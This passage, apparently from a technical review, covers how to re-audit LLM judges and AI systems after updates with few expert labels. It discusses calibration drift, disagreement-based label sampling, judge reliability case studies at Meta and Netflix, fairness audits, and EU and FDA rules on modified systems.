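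Changes in the inputs were no more useful. In at least half of the transfers, a simple classifier could tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so an alarm based on inputs would have gone off. But reusing a temperature scaling fitted to the old task made the probabilities worse in only 13% of transfers, so most of these alarms would have been about corrections that still helped.

The paper mainly studies the accuracy gap, the difference between the two tasks in the share of answers that are right. A larger gap did not reliably mean that a correction helped less. The correlation between the gap and the change in error from logistic scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it was 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task, so it saves no expert time.

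An example from the paper's proofs shows why the gap is a poor guide. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are accurate on the old task. On the new task, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are right. The overall share of right answers is 50% on both tasks and the gap is zero, but every prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

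The researchers conclude that a few labels are better used to fit a new correction. With 16 labels from the new task, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.171 on average and made it worse in 9% of transfers. Logistic scaling fitted to the old task lowered it by only 0.052 and made it worse in 34%. But most of this difference comes from the type of correction, since temperature scaling fitted to the old task lowered the score by 0.147. The 16 new labels probably helped, but much less than the comparison suggests.

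These results also come from changes of task, which are usually more drastic than an update to one system. Each task had only 40 questions, and the labels came from answer keys, unit tests and text-matching rules, not from people. The results are still a good reason to distrust a label-free estimate of how far a calibration has drifted, but they don't rule out using a sudden change in inputs or scores to decide when to call in the experts.

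A check that needs no new labels works better when the old labels are still valid after the update, as they were for the stored harmless prompts used to check activation probes.

### An expiry date for an audit

Even without an alarm, an evaluator has to decide when to audit again. Wang gives a simple rule, in which an audit expires after a time

t = δ/λ

Here δ is the largest error the evaluator will tolerate, and λ, which earlier meant the size of a bet, is now the rate at which the error grows. Wang states the rule for calibration error, but the same division works for a pass rate. If an evaluator tolerates an error of five points and the calibration drifts by one point a month, the audit stays valid for five months. Wang's own figures for this period range from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading.

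The drift rate λ is usually a guess. Suppose an evaluator measures it with two sets of 200 audits, six months apart, and finds that the average residual has moved by six points. The estimated drift is one point a month, but sampling error gives a 95% interval from about zero to two. The audit could therefore expire in as little as two and a half months, or never.

The rule also assumes that the calibration starts with no error. The original 200 audits with PPI++ gave an estimate with a margin of error of 4.3 points. If the estimate was already wrong by that much in the same direction as the drift, only 0.7 points of the tolerance would remain, and the audit would expire in about three weeks.

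Steady drift is a reasonable assumption if the users' questions change gradually, but updates to the system or the judge cause sudden jumps. In the running example, a single update caused a jump of more than twice the five-point tolerance. An evaluator relying on an expiry date based on past months of slow drift would have had no warning of it. Evaluators should therefore treat the date as the latest time for a new audit and check again after every update.

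## Re-auditing an updated system with few new labels

After an update, an evaluator still has the old cases, the old version's outputs and the experts' verdicts. Running the old cases through the new version takes only computing time. Expert labels that describe the input, such as whether a patient's message is urgent, stay valid and can be used to score any version's output. A verdict on a particular answer carries over only where the new version gives the same answer. If 150 of 200 audited answers stay the same, experts have to read only the other 50 answers, which takes about 12 hours instead of the 50 hours needed for all 200.

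Old cases alone aren't enough, though. Users may have started asking about other things, and developers often tune a system on the cases it failed. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a sample is no longer fresh for a new version if results from that sample helped shape the version. Auditors therefore need to label some new cases, and they can compare the two versions' outputs to choose which ones.

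### Why agreement needs no labels

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, builds a method on a simple identity. Give each output a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. For any input, subtract the old version's loss from the new version's. If both versions give the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference is zero. The change in the error rate, Δ, therefore comes entirely from the share d of inputs on which the outputs differ:

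Δ = d × (average loss difference on those inputs)

That average lies between −1 and 1, so Δ lies between −d and d. If two versions of a system that sorts messages into urgent and routine differ on 3% of messages, we know without labeling any of them that the new version's error rate is at most three percentage points higher.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and experts find that the old version was right on 550 of these and the new one on 450. The error rate has risen by 100 in 10,000, or one percentage point. Both versions may have misjudged hundreds of the other 9,000 messages, but those shared mistakes don't affect the difference.

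The same reasoning gives the number of labels needed. Each labelled disagreement counts as +1 or −1, so the average of m of them has a standard error of about 1/√m, and multiplying by d gives a standard error of about d/√m for Δ. An evaluator therefore needs about d²/ε² labels to reduce this to a tolerance ε. In a random sample of n messages, most differences are zero and the standard error is about √(d/n), so the same tolerance takes about d/ε² labels. With d = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, an evaluator needs 25 labels when labelling only disagreements and 250 when labelling a random sample. About 25 of those 250 would be disagreements, and the other 225 would not help measure the change.

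These figures leave out constants. Both become about six times larger for an ordinary test with an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point rise when the versions are equally good. Experts would then label about 155 messages instead of 1,550, which at fifteen minutes each would take 39 hours instead of almost 390.

### A free tier and a paid tier

Balachandran's method first runs both versions on incoming traffic and keeps an anytime-valid interval for d, the rate at which they differ. Once the upper end of the interval falls below the tolerance, the method certifies the update without any labels. If the versions never differ, a single check at a one-percentage-point tolerance would take about 300 inputs, and continuous checking takes more.

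If d is too large for that, the second tier has people label a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. The method classifies the update as safe if the whole interval for Δ is below ε, and as a regression if the whole interval is above zero. A safe update can therefore still be slightly worse than the old system. With a two-point tolerance, both verdicts would be correct for an update that raises the error rate by one point.

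An LLM judge can choose which disagreements people see first. As long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection, a bad judge can waste labels but can't bias the result. This guarantee no longer holds if the choice depends on the outcome, such as when a team labels cases because users complained about them. In Balachandran's tests, letting a judge choose made little difference to the number of labels.

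### Tests on 785 updates

The tests covered 785 pairs of old and new models. In 715 pairs, both models were small classifiers built on the same fixed features of texts, documents or images. The other 70 pairs were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort short texts into categories. The labels came from the datasets, not from expert audits.

With a one-point tolerance, 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates finished without using any labels. In the 163 audits where the versions differed on more than 1% of inputs, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling with the same kind of interval. The method detected 651 of 660 regressions of at least two points within 5,000 inputs and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

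The 56% depends heavily on which updates were included. Most of the benign ones were mild, such as quantisation or retraining with a new random seed, and typically changed no more than 0.05% of outputs. Some of the fine-tuned language models differed from their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs.

Labeling only the disagreements also saved less than the formula predicts, cutting the number of labels by a factor of seven to nine rather than about 60. At this tolerance, the number of labels grew in proportion to d, not d², at roughly 20,000 × d. The median of 327 labels therefore corresponds to a d of about 1.6%, for which d²/ε² is only about 3. An interval that must stay valid under constant checking starts out very wide, and narrowing it takes many labels even when disagreements are few.

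A separate comparison used one stream of inputs for each pair and gave every method the same kind of interval.

| Where the labels go | Median labels, d up to 1% (246 pairs) | Median labels, d from 1% to 20% (29 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 1,476 | 2,098 |
| Random cases, with PPI-style correction | 2,232 | 2,845 |
| Cases a judge finds suspicious | 1,474 | 1,949 |
| Disagreements only | 0 | 70 |

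Balachandran had to adapt the rival methods to this task, and other researchers might tune them to perform better. But the gap in the last column is too wide for tuning alone to explain, and the identity predicts it.

A high d doesn't by itself show that an update is harmful, and an update's purpose doesn't show that it is safe. One kind of update simplified a classifier's weights to reduce computation, much as quantisation does. It typically changed 15% of outputs and lowered accuracy by 14 points, so almost every change was for the worse.

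Small declines that each pass an audit can also accumulate over many updates. Balachandran divides the allowed risk of a false verdict among successive audits, which keeps the total risk below 5% however many there are. Yet ten updates could each be correctly certified at a one-point tolerance and together raise the error rate by almost ten points. Lonkar prevents this by comparing each new version's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of its immediate predecessor. If the developer later replaces the reference, a separate test limits how much worse the new one may be. The total decline then can't exceed the sum of the limits, which everyone can see.

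### When every answer is different

The identity covers predictions scored against a fixed label. It doesn't help with open-ended text graded by a judge. A chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so d is close to 1, and the identity shows only that the error rate has changed by less than 100 percentage points. Comparing the judge's grades instead of the texts doesn't solve this, because experts may pass one answer and fail another even when the judge gives both the same grade. Balachandran excludes such systems from the method's guarantees.

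The identity does apply when a developer replaces the judge and both judges grade the same answers. The expert's verdict on each answer is then the same for both judges, so to find out which judge is more accurate, experts need to read only the answers on which the two differ.

Short factual answers fall in between, because two versions can word the same correct answer differently. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) has a judge estimate the probability that each version's answer is correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly one version is right is 18% when both probabilities are 0.9 and 50% when both are 0.5, so a label is more likely to reveal a difference in the second case. With a single model as the judge, rival methods needed on average 1.17 to 2.76 times as many labels on two question sets, one of which had human-marked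 answers from five systems.

For longer answers, the safest course is to recalibrate for every version, as Lonkar recommends. The proposed test measures the new version's average improvement according to the judge, D, on n cases. It then measures by how much the judge overstates the improvement, W, on m separate cases that also have reference scores. The improvement is at least

D − √(2 ln(1/a)/n) − W − √(8 ln(1/a)/m)

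where a is the allowed risk of error for each of the two measurements. The formula assumes the least favourable spread of scores, which makes it very demanding. With a = 0.025 and m = 200, the last term alone is 0.38, so 200 expert-labelled cases could confirm an improvement only if it exceeded 38 percentage points.

In Lonkar's simulation, a judge overrated every new version by 0.25. Calibration cut the number of runs in which at least one harmful update got through from 2,997 of 3,000 to zero. But the test approved only 66% of good updates, because 5,000 calibration cases per version and measure were too few to approve them all. The simulation used extreme scores and involved no real system. It is a good argument for fresh calibration, but a team with a few hundred audits would do much better with PPI++ on a random sample from the new version.

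### Pooling old and new labels

An evaluator with only 50 new audits may be tempted to combine them with the old calibration. In the running example, the old calibration's estimate has a standard error of about two points, plus whatever bias the update has introduced. If the new version's true pass rate is 70%, an estimate from 50 new audits alone has a standard error of 6.5 points. Let w be the weight on the old estimate. The mean squared error of the combination, in squared points, is

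w²(2² + b²) + (1 − w)² × 6.5²

where b is the bias of the old estimate. The best weight is 6.5²/(6.5² + 2² + b²), which is 91% without bias, 59% for a bias of five points and 22% for the 12-point bias in the running example. The table shows the typical error for each choice.

| Weight on the old estimate | No bias | Bias of 5 points | Bias of 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
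| 22% | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 59% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 91% | 1.9 | 4.9 | 11.1 |

Giving the old estimate a small weight helps a little in every column. A large weight helps a lot if the update changed little, but makes the estimate much worse if the update changed a lot. The 50 new audits can't show which is the case, because they measure the bias only to within about 11 points either way. Pooling with a small weight chosen in advance therefore seems reasonable for a developer comparing internal versions. It is a poor basis for a published interval, because the interval's coverage would depend on a guess about b.

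### Declining to report a level

Sometimes the evaluator should not report a pass rate. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a panel of judges at Meta that had been in use for over a year before anyone measured it against audited labels from live traffic. For failures caused by the agent's own limitations, the panel's J was −0.022. A Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it would multiply every difference in scores by about −45, and the corrected pass rate would be meaningless.

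In the opposite case, late in the same study, the human reviewers' labels came to agree with the audit's reference labels on every measure. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy had become unmeasurable, not perfect, and that nobody should report a J for them after that point.

Lonkar's procedure has a similar outcome for updates, "inconclusive", in addition to acceptance and rejection. The old version stays in place after a rejection or an inconclusive result, but the record shows whether the new version failed or the sample was too small.

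### Weekly samples and reference sets

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix maintains LLM judges that check short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. During a five-week trial, the system checked hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Trained raters labelled about 300 of them. The sample included explanations that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles.

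At least three raters read each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as the truth. Each week, the team scores the judge and every rater against that majority. If the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, an alert goes off and the judge's rubric is tuned again. People review the result before it goes live.

This rule allows for hard weeks, but it can also miss a bad judge. If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so a judge could score as low as 0.59 without triggering an alert. Adding a fixed minimum to the moving one would prevent this.

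The alert never went off during the trial, so its value in practice is unproven. The weekly reading was still useful because it revealed faults that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. The team responds to recurring faults by changing the guidelines for raters and judges together. It also adds each week's labels to the old pool, which it uses to tune the rubric rather than to estimate a pass rate.

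Luo and Gao's business agents answer customers using a merchant's catalogue and written procedures. An automated judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators check a sample of those decisions, and experts can overrule them. The team adds the settled cases to reference sets, which it keeps renewing. It uses these sets to test reviewers, partly by mixing known cases into their ordinary work. It tests new versions of the judge on a separate, fixed set.

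Over repeated audits, the judge's J improved substantially.

| Audit | Failures due to the agent | Failures due to missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers assisted by the judge, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The figures have no confidence intervals, and the guidelines, judges and reviewers all changed during the period, so nobody can tell which change helped. A continuous record for one agent levelled off after four and a half months. The workflow settles a label when the judge and reviewer agree, so a mistake they share can be accepted as correct. Luo and Gao recommend measuring J again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the reference process, the judge's prompt or its underlying model.

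Because expert labels are expensive, some teams use the outcomes of ordinary work instead. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a judge of AI-written code at Meta using records of which changes the company had merged or abandoned. The old judge dated from an earlier version of the coding agent's workflow. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, measures each judge's performance on changes kept out of the calibration.

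| Changes | Old judge | Recalibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
| 17 from the current workflow | 10 right (π = 0.16) | 13 right (π = 0.51) |
| 16 from older workflows | 12 right (π = 0.50) | 8 right (π = −0.02) |

The reversal fits the idea that a calibration applies to only one version of a system, and it is a reason to be careful about pooling old labels. But the gain on current changes comes from three verdicts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.74.

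Merging is also a doubtful substitute for an expert's verdict. Before the calibration, a language model read each change with its outcome and set aside those whose outcome it couldn't explain. In a larger set of 512 changes, it set aside 60% of those abandoned after review. Of the 38 reviewer comments that gave a reason for abandoning these, only 14 pointed to a problem visible in the code. Others mentioned duplicates or a clean-up program that closes old requests. A developer can use merge outcomes to keep a judge roughly up to date, but still needs expert verdicts to know how often the code is good.

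### Fairness after an update

Some properties can be audited without expert verdicts. Statistical parity, for example, compares how often a model decides in favour of two groups, such as men and women applying for loans. An auditor who can run the new version on stored applications can calculate the gap between the groups' approval rates directly. The disagreement between the old and new versions again limits how much this gap can change. If the versions differ on 1% of women's applications and 3% of men's, the approval rates can change by at most one and three percentage points respectively, so the gap can change by at most four.

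The task is harder if the auditor has to approve updates in advance. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, assume that the owner names a class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's parity gap from a sample of its decisions, then looks for models in the class with the same gap. The auditor needs a larger sample if the models could treat the two groups in more varied ways. For a class of 1,000 models, a five-point tolerance and a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 86,000 decisions. No sample is large enough if the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions.

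They tested the approach on criminal-justice and student data by replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. The text gives an error of less than half a point in the estimated gap, but the summary of results for 1,000 samples lists errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points. Even an exact estimate would measure only the gap between groups, which can stay the same after an update while the new model makes more mistakes about both groups.

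### What the law requires after a change

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance. A routine retraining may therefore need no new assessment, even though a smaller, unplanned change might.

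Article 72 also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. These duties do not yet apply in practice. An amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article on the EU's "Digital Omnibus".

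A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

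Neither the Act nor the guidance specifies how many expert labels an updated system needs. A manufacturer can state in the test protocol how many new labels it will collect, the largest acceptable decline and what happens if the result is inconclusive. Balachandran's method produces a record that would suit such documentation, listing the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict and the number of labels used. In the preprint, Balachandran cites regulation as motivation but does not claim that the record would satisfy the law.
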